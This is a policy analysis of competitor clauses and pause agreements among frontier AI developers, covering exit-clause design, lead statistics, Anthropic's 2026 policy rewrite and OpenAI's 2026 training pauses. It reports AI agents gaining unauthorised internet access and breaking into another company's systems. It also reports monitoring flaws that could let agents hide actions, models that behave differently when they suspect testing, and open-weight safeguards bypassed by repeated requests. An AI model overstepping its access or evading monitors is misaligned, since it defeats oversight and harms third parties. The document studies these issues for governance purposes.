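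Notice and consultation give members time to correct a misunderstanding before one restart causes another. In the earlier example, A prepared to resume because of a rumour about C, and B then restarted because of A's preparations. Under a notice rule, A would have to report what it had heard, and C could show that it was only running tests. Governments could also use the time to press a careless rival to repair its model. But a slow exit leaves a paused developer exposed for longer, so the notice period should last weeks rather than months.

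The agreement can also limit how far a member goes after a trigger. If an outsider's model is dangerous and unprotected, the agreement might let a member match its capability but not exceed it. This matters most when several members are released, because small increases compound. Suppose each may train a model 5 per cent larger than the largest in existence. After six steps, the largest model would be about 34 per cent bigger. If members may only match the outsider, the limit stays at the outsider's level. Keeping a member's other safeguards in force also prevents the least careful company from setting the standard for all of them.

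A limit can treat training and release differently. Commenting on Amodei's plan, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, Outlook India reported. A coalition's exit clause could let a member build a model to match a competitor's and use it for defensive work, but not put it on the market. This would help against misuse by customers, but it wouldn't help much against a model that might escape its developer's control, because that danger begins inside the laboratory.

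Public disclosure answers the complaint that a clause lets companies resume without embarrassment. A member invoking the clause would publish the trigger, the assessors' finding and the absolute risk of its own model. It could use a confidential annex for details that would help attackers. The body should also publish the requests it refuses, so that other members can see when a company keeps applying on weak evidence, which is some indication of its intentions.

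If the pause resumes when the trigger lapses, a brief event doesn't end it permanently. In the earlier game, quick correction undid most of the damage from false alarms. A developer can't unlearn what it discovered while training, but it can stop the training and lock away the model. The release should expire automatically unless the assessors renew it, so that the member has to justify continuing.

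None of these changes would satisfy someone who believes a company must never impose a catastrophic risk, whatever its rivals do. They also would not reassure a developer that expects to lose business to a careful competitor.

### How much an exit should cost

Even a narrow clause needs a penalty for using it. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments repeatedly set barriers to each other's goods. Both gain if barriers stay low, but domestic industries sometimes press for protection much harder than expected.

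A government under such pressure can keep its barriers low, break the agreement, or use an escape clause and bear a penalty that both sides agreed beforehand. Breaking the agreement ends future cooperation, but a government that bears the penalty remains in good standing. The trade institution confirms that the government has borne the penalty, so that the other side knows cooperation is continuing, but it doesn't have to enforce the penalty itself.

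Rosendorff and Milner found that an escape clause works best when the penalty for using it is moderate. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause often and lose much of the benefit of the agreement. If it is too high, they hardly use the clause, and an unusually strong shock is more likely to end the agreement. A moderate penalty makes an agreement last longer and governments more willing to sign it.

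The same reasoning applies to a paused developer. Suppose the developer values its good standing with the coalition at 8. In nine quarters out of ten, it would gain 2 by resuming, but in the tenth a dangerous rival raises that gain to 10.

| Price of using the exit | Ordinary quarter | Quarter with a dangerous rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the exit, for a net gain of 1 | Uses the exit, for a net gain of 9 |
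| 5 | Stays paused | Uses the exit, for a net gain of 5 |
| 9 | Stays paused | Leaves the coalition, because that brings 2 and the exit only 1 |

Any price between 2 and 8 works. If the exit costs more than 8, the developer leaves the coalition the first time a dangerous rival appears. With two such developers facing independent shocks, the coalition has a 43 per cent chance of surviving one year and an 8 per cent chance of surviving three.

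The example also shows why it is hard to set a penalty for using an exit clause in a single company's policy. If the company loses only 1.5 by amending its promise, it will amend it in an ordinary quarter to gain 2. No penalty can then both deter casual use of the exit and keep the company in the agreement. The coalition has to make membership valuable, or leaving damaging, before it can demand much from members that use the exit.

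A government can remove a tariff after the pressure passes, but an AI developer that resumes for a few months may have a better model for years. Whatever the developer must give up to use the exit clause therefore has to offset that lasting advantage, or the agreement has to stop the developer from using the model. Governments in the trade model also respond to their own domestic pressures, while one dangerous outsider could lead every member of an AI coalition to use the exit clause in the same week.

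### A sample clause

Six developers could combine these choices in the following clause, whose numbers are illustrative.

1. Members do not train any model above an agreed capability ceiling. The pause begins 30 days after the fifth of the six named developers signs.
2. A member may request release if a developer outside the agreement has a model above the ceiling that crosses a listed danger threshold without the required safeguards. Losing the lead is not a ground for release.
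3. Two independent assessment teams, which the coalition funds jointly, must each find it at least 90 per cent likely that these conditions hold. Rumours, chip purchases and another member's preparations are not enough by themselves.
4. The member gives the coalition and the relevant governments 21 days' notice. The teams investigate during this time, and the outsider may respond or add safeguards.
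5. If both teams confirm the trigger, the member may train a model as capable as the outsider's and use it internally. It keeps its other safeguards, and may release the model only if the teams find that this would not meaningfully raise overall risk.
6. The member publishes the absolute risk of its model. It also devotes a quarter of the computing power it uses under the release to safety research, and shares the results with the coalition.
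7. The release ends after 60 days unless both teams confirm the trigger again. It ends immediately if they find that the outsider has withdrawn its model or added the safeguards. The member then stops training and locks away any model above the ceiling.

#### A rumoured training run

Suppose five developers have signed, and one of them hears that a sixth, which hasn't signed, is training a model far above the ceiling. That member asks to be released from the pause. The assessment teams find that the outsider's data centre is drawing a great deal of power, but it could be using that power to serve customers. They put the chance of a dangerous training run at 40 per cent and refuse the request. The member stays paused, and the others can't treat its preparations as a reason to restart.

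The clause prevents an unnecessary race if the rumour was false, but delays the member if it was true. Suppose the outsider began training on 1 January and releases an unprotected model on 1 May. The member gives notice that day and may start training on 22 May. If it also needs four months to train, it will match the outsider in late September, nearly five months after the release.

Some developers would leave rather than accept such a delay. The coalition could shorten it by admitting evidence from government intelligence agencies or by negotiating inspections of the outsider's data centre. It could also let members prepare chips and staff in advance, provided they reported this. Lowering the standard of evidence to 40 per cent would shorten the delay further, but most of the restarts it allowed would be mistakes.

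#### A confirmed unsafe release

Now suppose the outsider releases a model that gives ordinary users substantial help with biological weapons and has no effective filters. Both teams can test it directly, and they confirm the danger within 21 days. The outsider ignores requests to add protections. The member may then train a model of the same capability to help detect and counter attacks, but still may not let the public use its model.

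On 1 July, the outsider adds filters, and the teams find that the filters work. The member has to stop training after less than six weeks, with little to show for what it spent. It may feel cheated, but the restored pause covers everyone in the coalition, and the danger that justified the exit is now smaller.

If the outsider had published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies, and users could remove the filters. The teams would therefore probably renew the member's release from the pause every 60 days as long as the model remained dangerous. The member could keep its matching model but would need a new trigger to go further.

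### What a coalition needs

A single company can write and interpret its own thresholds, but a coalition needs a common ceiling, common tests and assessors who can compare its members. It also needs to treat a cheating member differently from an outsider, because members have accepted inspections and penalties. The coalition can therefore try to stop a member's violation before letting anyone match it.

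Governments would probably have to help by protecting members from competition law and making the penalties for leaving large enough to deter it. A government might, for example, reserve large public contracts for members in good standing, or license frontier training only for them. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the American and Chinese governments to discuss pacing directly. Such talks would matter here because a coalition of American companies can't impose these penalties on a Chinese company.

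A coalition must also decide who may resume. Suppose an outsider's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of five members would add an independent 5 per cent risk by matching it. The total risk would rise to about 30 per cent if all five resumed, compared with 14.5 per cent if only one did. The clause above doesn't settle who may resume, because it lets each member apply separately.

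A coalition of five developers could let one member resume while the other four stayed paused. A company acting alone can't make that choice for the others, which is one of the strongest reasons to negotiate an exit jointly. But the member that resumed would gain experience with more capable models while its competitors waited. The coalition could ask it to share its defensive tools and hand over any profits from the model it built to match the outside competitor's. Otherwise, the four paused members would have a strong reason to ask to be released too.

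## How soon a rival's progress would end a pause

If a developer may resume once it loses its lead, the record since 2024 suggests that roughly four in five pauses would end within six months. If it may resume only after a rival crosses the same danger threshold, the pause could last from about two months to more than half a year, depending on which rivals count. Poorly safeguarded models appear so often that a clause triggered by weak safeguards alone would hardly delay anyone.

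### Losing the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that 17 models topped the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. This median overstates how quickly rivals overtake the leader, because the count restarts whenever a company beats its own record. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98. Epoch counts these as two stays at the top, although no rival overtook OpenAI during those 194 days.

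If leads are counted by company instead, the median lead between February 2024 and September 2026 lasted 84 days. Google led for only 23 days in late 2025, while OpenAI had led for 216 days before that.

There are fewer than ten such leads, so a near tie can change the median. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released record-setting models, and the 84-day figure is calculated with OpenAI in the lead because its model scored 0.3 points higher. The calculation also puts Anthropic in the lead from June, when ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's later table instead has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to Fable 5's 161.00. If Fable 5 never led, the median falls to 72 days. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 0.29-point gap in the later table equals about a week of progress.

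One way to estimate how many pauses would outlast a lead is to assume that a leader is equally likely to lose its place in any week, however long it has led. The lengths of leads then follow an exponential distribution. With a median of 12 weeks, the chance that a lead survives t weeks is 0.5^(t/12), or about 22 per cent for 26 weeks.

| Length of pause | Chance the lead survives, counting by company | Chance the lead survives, counting every new record |
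|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 71% | 55% |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 30% |
| 26 weeks | 22% | 8% |
| 52 weeks | 5% | Under 1% |

A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in 2026, would usually end before a rival caught up with the paused developer. In a year-long pause, a rival would almost always catch up first, and the clause would let the developer resume early.

Even the figures by company probably overstate how long a paused leader would stay ahead, since the companies in the sample kept releasing models. OpenAI's 216-day lead depended on four models: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If OpenAI had released nothing after o3 in April 2025, xAI's Grok 4 would have caught up on 9 July, after 12 weeks instead of 31. This assumes xAI would have built the same model anyway.

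The index also doesn't measure a "significant lead", which Anthropic's 2026 promise leaves undefined. A company ahead by a fraction of a point has no such lead to lose. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026, it was five points ahead of the best model from any other company, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate. Fable 5 closed almost the whole gap on 9 June, less than seven weeks later. Rivals advance in jumps, so a large lead in one month is weak evidence of a large lead in the next.

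Other indexes can rank a different company first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the reverse of Epoch's order. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and later that month OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a 5.5-point advantage over it on a test of multistep professional work. A company looking for a reason to resume could cite whichever measure showed it behind, unless its clause specified one in advance.

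### A rival crosses the same threshold

A narrower clause lets the developer resume only when a rival's model reaches the capability threshold that caused the pause. Under this clause, the pause can last longer if rivals are further behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

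Those estimates cover general ability, but a dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such skill, cybersecurity, in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

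GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

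All these lags measure the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched, and the follower may need more or less time to match today's leader. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 51, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

A sudden jump at the frontier can leave followers with much more catching up to do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, up from 78.5 per cent for its previous best cyber model. AISI warned that the lags it measured don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A pause could also slow followers, because some may train on the leader's outputs and would have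 nothing new to copy.

#### Closer rivals and their declarations

Other leading American companies can reach a threshold much sooner. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first treated a product as High capability in biology and chemistry on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent. If Anthropic had paused in May until a rival crossed a comparable threshold, the pause could have ended after eight weeks. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models were that dangerous, so the dates show when each became worried, which may not be when their models became equally capable.

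For other dangers, companies' declarations are hard to compare. OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, but Anthropic's scaling policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether that model was also Critical.

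OpenAI and Anthropic also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI defines that level roughly as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model is far more demanding, so OpenAI could reach its threshold long before Anthropic does, even if their models were equally useful.

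The length of a pause can depend more on which rivals count than on which threshold is used. Suppose a developer had paused on 1 September 2026 because its model was Critical for cybersecurity. If a close competitor needed eight weeks to catch up, as in the biological example, the pause would have ended in late October. If only open-weight developers counted and their lag stayed at six to seven months, the pause would have lasted until March or April 2027.

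### A release without comparable safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 clause applies only if a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Testers can check an open-weight model's safeguards soon after its release, and they usually find them weak. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive cyber work without resisting. Even a model better trained against misuse would be vulnerable, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

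According to Epoch's table, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek released at least six open-weight models between late January and mid-June 2026. A clause that depended only on a rival's safeguards could have let a paused developer resume about once a month. This trigger is narrow because it also requires the rival's system to be dangerous.

That requirement may already be met for cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks, so a rival with a High cyber system and no comparable safeguards has probably existed since June.

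OpenAI could reasonably reject the comparison as too weak, because its clause requires rigorous confirmation. GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks, and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. But the GLM models can do real harm. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Even if OpenAI accepted such evidence, it should not relax the safeguards on Astra, because it has promised not to raise overall risk meaningfully and Astra could help attackers do things that GLM-5.3 cannot.

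A closed rival's safeguards are harder to judge. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos doesn't. Someone who tested only Fable would learn little about how Anthropic screens and supervises the customers who get Mythos. Anthropic reports that Fable blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor. This could mean that its filters block fewer harmless requests by mistake, or that they miss more of the dangerous ones. A competitor couldn't tell which without knowing what was in the requests.

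Nobody has to run the necessary tests, either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. Government testers examined GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 anyway. A clause that required an official finding could still leave a developer waiting if testers skipped the next dangerous model.

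### What outsiders can learn before a release

Rivals' unreleased models matter most when a clause depends on what a competitor will soon develop. Outsiders usually learn about these models only if the developer gives them access or publishes something. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's research progress, though with many uncertainties. Few competitors could have made that estimate from public information.

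Anthropic has also promised to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The promise covers risks from automated research and from models that might sabotage important work. If every developer did the same, a paused company would usually learn of a rival's dangerous model about a month after the rival recognised the danger, though the rival itself would decide when it had done so.

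The computing power used to train a rival's models is another clue to its progress, but a poor one. Epoch's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. It is more confident about some open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2. Outsiders therefore have the weakest estimates for the closed models that are most likely to overtake a paused leader.

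Tests can also mislead testers who have full access. Anthropic acknowledged that suspicion of being tested appears more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of its other recent models, which makes it harder to predict how the two will behave in real use. If a developer can't be sure how its own model behaves, a competitor will struggle to show that it is unsafe.

### False alarms over six months

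With evidence this poor, a paused developer will sometimes wrongly conclude that a rival has met the trigger. Suppose it watches five rivals and each month has an independent 5 per cent chance of making this mistake about each one. Over six months it has 30 chances to make the mistake, so the probability that it never does is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. If one mistaken finding ends the pause for good, half of such pauses would end in less than three months.

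Real progress by rivals would shorten pauses further. If the developer also has a 22 per cent chance of keeping its lead for six months, and the two risks are independent, only about 5 per cent of pauses would survive both.

The result depends heavily on how many rivals the clause covers. With one rival instead of five, the chance of six months without a false alarm rises to 74 per cent. With five rivals, the developer could get the same chance by cutting its monthly error rate to 1 per cent, for instance by requiring outside confirmation. To raise the chance to 80 per cent, it would have to keep the rate below about 0.75 per cent.

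The 5 per cent error rate is an assumption, as nobody has enough experience with these clauses to measure one. The errors also may not be independent. If a single false rumour about a chip shipment made all five rivals look close to a breakthrough, the five mistakes would happen together and end the pause only once. The pause would then be more likely to survive than the calculation implies.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

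*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to suggest that it can backfire for paused developers to learn as much as they can about their rivals. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum m, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

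A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of hostility between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, neither of which can do better by changing its choice alone, the results are as follows, with safety never going above 1:

- If the teams know nobody's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of m/(2e).
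- If each team knows only its own ability x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both know everything, the leader chooses d/e, where d is its lead in ability.

In the last case, the leader can't take more precautions without making it worthwhile for the other team to drop its own and win. A narrow lead therefore forces the leader to take large risks. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to reduce its precautions, since a small reduction probably won't decide the result. The table gives the chance of disaster for three combinations of m and e.

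| What the teams know | m = 2, e = 1 | m = 2, e = 0.5 | m = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 19% | 56% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 23% | 42% |

The safest case is also the least realistic, because a real developer knows a good deal about its own models. The question for a paused company is whether it should learn about its rival too. Learning about the rival raises the risk when ability counts for more than corner-cutting (m = 2), but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent when the two count equally (m = 1) and hostility is moderate. In the second case, each team cuts safety heavily because it fears a close race, and by learning about its rival it would often discover that it has room to be careful.

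The model applies most directly to a clause based on losing the lead. A paused leader that learns its rival is a month behind has a strong reason to resume, while one that can't tell how close its rival is might wait. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, and they cannot pause, reach an agreement or see each other's precautions. Real developers could also use information about each other to do these things. If two companies have promised to pause, evidence that the other is keeping its promise gives each a reason to stay paused, even when both know they are almost level.

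## What companies did when their promises were tested

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by December 2026. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because the company would have to announce any adjustment it made. It is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta have not used their looser conditions, since neither company promised to tell anyone when a rival's conduct had influenced its decision.

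Companies have also had few occasions to use these clauses. A clause matters only when a company's own rules are holding it back, and until 2026 developers could mostly meet their rules. The harder requirements did not yet apply when Anthropic, which had written the earliest of these clauses, dropped the promise that its clause limited.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and the company never had to act on it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow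 down alone without regulation. In other remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn. He expected the company to lose relevance if it stopped while others went ahead, and saw no sense in stopping if it was not adding risk.

This is close to the reasoning in Anthropic's old footnote, but the footnote applied only if a rival was dangerous and poorly protected. When Anthropic announced the change, it cited ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that it could hardly meet alone. It did not claim that any rival met the footnote's conditions. Amending the policy gave Anthropic more freedom than the footnote could have, without having to show anything about a particular competitor.

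Anthropic had never fully defined the protections for its most dangerous future models, so it could also have kept the promise in name by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. The company says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky's account helps explain why Anthropic acted so early. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, at which point the policy would have required protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. A clause that helps only after a rival has become dangerous is of little use to a company that expects to face such a pause or restrictions.

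Karnofsky also thought the promise was already doing harm. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its protections would be strong enough, although he doesn't think it made unreasonable judgements as a result. The policy drew security work towards a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He worries that less glamorous security work suffered. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights.

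The policy contained a competitor clause throughout this period, so the clause evidently did not relieve the pressure. One likely reason is that people had come to treat the policy as a set of hard commitments despite the clause, which Karnofsky says he had not expected. Supporters hope that such a clause will make a company more honest about its own models, but it can hardly do so if staff don't believe they may use it.

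He credits the same policy with getting departments that had other priorities to cooperate on Anthropic's filters against biological misuse. He thinks most of that effect came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and little from the threat of a pause. If he is right, Anthropic lost little by dropping the threat. But he led the rewrite, and nobody can yet compare the work done under the two policies.

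Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. Releasing a poorly protected model would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more under the old promise, and they think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's new Risk Reports. But they value the public list of safety goals that accompanies those reports, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. They think whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

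Under the old policy, a model that reached a certain ability could trigger a halt. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was also concerned that without such thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that would prompt a response.

### How binding the promise had been

Much of the anger came from people who thought Anthropic had promised more than it now admitted. In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

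Habryka recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning it could not give in to temptation later. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, a requirement Karnofsky thought the company had no plausible way to meet in time. Habryka considers the rewrite a broken promise, although he thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it.

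Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff benefited from the promise while giving up little. He says they used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and says this showed poor judgement. But he thinks Habryka took Hubinger's comment out of context, and he doubts that the policy made regulation less likely.

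Hubinger defends himself by saying that he had only described where the lines were and had never claimed that they would not move. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for people thinking otherwise. But he objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable, because that would make companies afraid to admit mistakes, and he wants critics to judge whether the new policy is better than the old one.

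The text of the policy supports Karnofsky, but people can reasonably give little weight to a footnote when a company's own employees describe the promise as binding. Many people seem to have believed Anthropic because they overlooked the clause or assumed the company would never use it, which weakens the claim that a competitor clause makes a promise more believable. The clause also gave Anthropic little protection from their anger when it changed course. Such a clause might work better if the company mentioned it whenever it mentioned the promise.

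Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of silently breaking the commitment later. But Anthropic could have told outsiders sooner. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, 13 months before the public saw it. A competitor that held back during those months because Anthropic had promised to do the same would have been relying on a promise Anthropic was already considering replacing.

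### The pauses of 2026

After the rewrite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said that AI companies promise expensive safety measures and then break those promises when it is time to keep them, and that he could recall only one exception. OpenAI partly departed from this pattern later that year. Its framework required safeguards while developing a Critical model, and when Astra seemed likely to be one, the company slowed its work to strengthen them.

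OpenAI paused three kinds of work between July and October 2026. All three pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The date of 28 August comes from OpenAI's later post on Astra, and the other details come from OpenAI and The Tribune.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | What had to come first | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
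| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Until 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI did not cite a rival's progress as a reason for ending any of these pauses. Anthropic reported on 31 August that for several weeks it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models train. It described the suspension as part of its security and alignment work.

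Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pauses, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI still reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused after the two weeks, until the company could move them to more secure systems.

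One of OpenAI's new rules makes stopping the default. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads, by contrast, uncertainty about rivals is often a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart in October. After repairing the flaws its security tests had exposed, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw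 that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

The public learned of the restart 22 days after it happened, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. A competitor that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks longer than it had promised. The delay would also have given each company a reason to suspect that the other had secretly restarted. A joint pause would therefore need a rule requiring members to announce a restart in advance.

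In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal condition for restarting. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it. If it published such documents, outsiders could at least examine its reasons for resuming.

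### Why short pauses say little about long ones

A two-week pause hardly tests whether a company will hold back while rivals overtake it. Based on how long companies have led since 2024, a rival would overtake the leader during an estimated 9 per cent of 11-day pauses and 95 per cent of year-long ones. OpenAI probably had no strong reason to consider its competitor clause in September, because it resumed work before a rival could gain much.

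It could also see how the pause would end, because engineers know how to repair a flaw in a network and can test the repair within days. A company that pauses because it doesn't know how to control a model has no known repair to test, and the longer it waits, the more reason its staff and investors have to ask whether the danger is real.

These companies also had selfish reasons to stop. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI risked further embarrassment and possible legal trouble if it carried on and the same thing happened again. A company that pauses before any incident, because of what a model might do, has much less of this incentive. Outsiders also see only the pauses that companies announce, not when a company considered pausing and decided against it.

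Suppose observers think a company is equally likely to be steadfast or opportunistic. After an embarrassing incident, a steadfast company has a 90 per cent chance of pausing for two weeks, and an opportunistic one has an 80 per cent chance, because even an opportunist wants to avoid a second incident. If the company pauses, observers should raise the probability that it is steadfast only from 50 to 53 per cent. A year-long pause would be much stronger evidence. If a steadfast company had an 80 per cent chance of completing one and an opportunistic company had an 8 per cent chance, a completed pause would raise the probability from 50 to 91 per cent.

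The pauses show that a leading developer can decide on its own to stop important work quickly and accept real losses. That counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But we can't tell from the pauses what OpenAI would have done if the repairs had taken until the following summer.

### Amendment under California's SB 53

OpenAI wants its revised Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, so the new version may well be stricter. But the company could also use the revision to loosen or remove the competitor clause's four conditions.

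California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts some limits on such changes. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They don't need the state's approval, and the law doesn't list acceptable justifications, so a developer could cite its competitors' progress.

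If a developer departs from its framework without changing it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This is a small sum for the companies concerned, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, which makes it riskier to drop a safeguard quietly.

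Using a competitor clause would probably not breach SB 53 if the clause were in the published framework and the developer met its conditions, because the developer would still be following the framework. A court could find a breach if the developer had not met them. For example, if a company with OpenAI's clause in its framework relaxed its safeguards because of a rumour about a rival, the attorney general could argue that it had broken the framework by acting without the rigorous confirmation the clause requires. A voluntary standard of evidence would then have legal force. That is a good reason to put the clause in the framework, but it also gives companies a reason to word it loosely.

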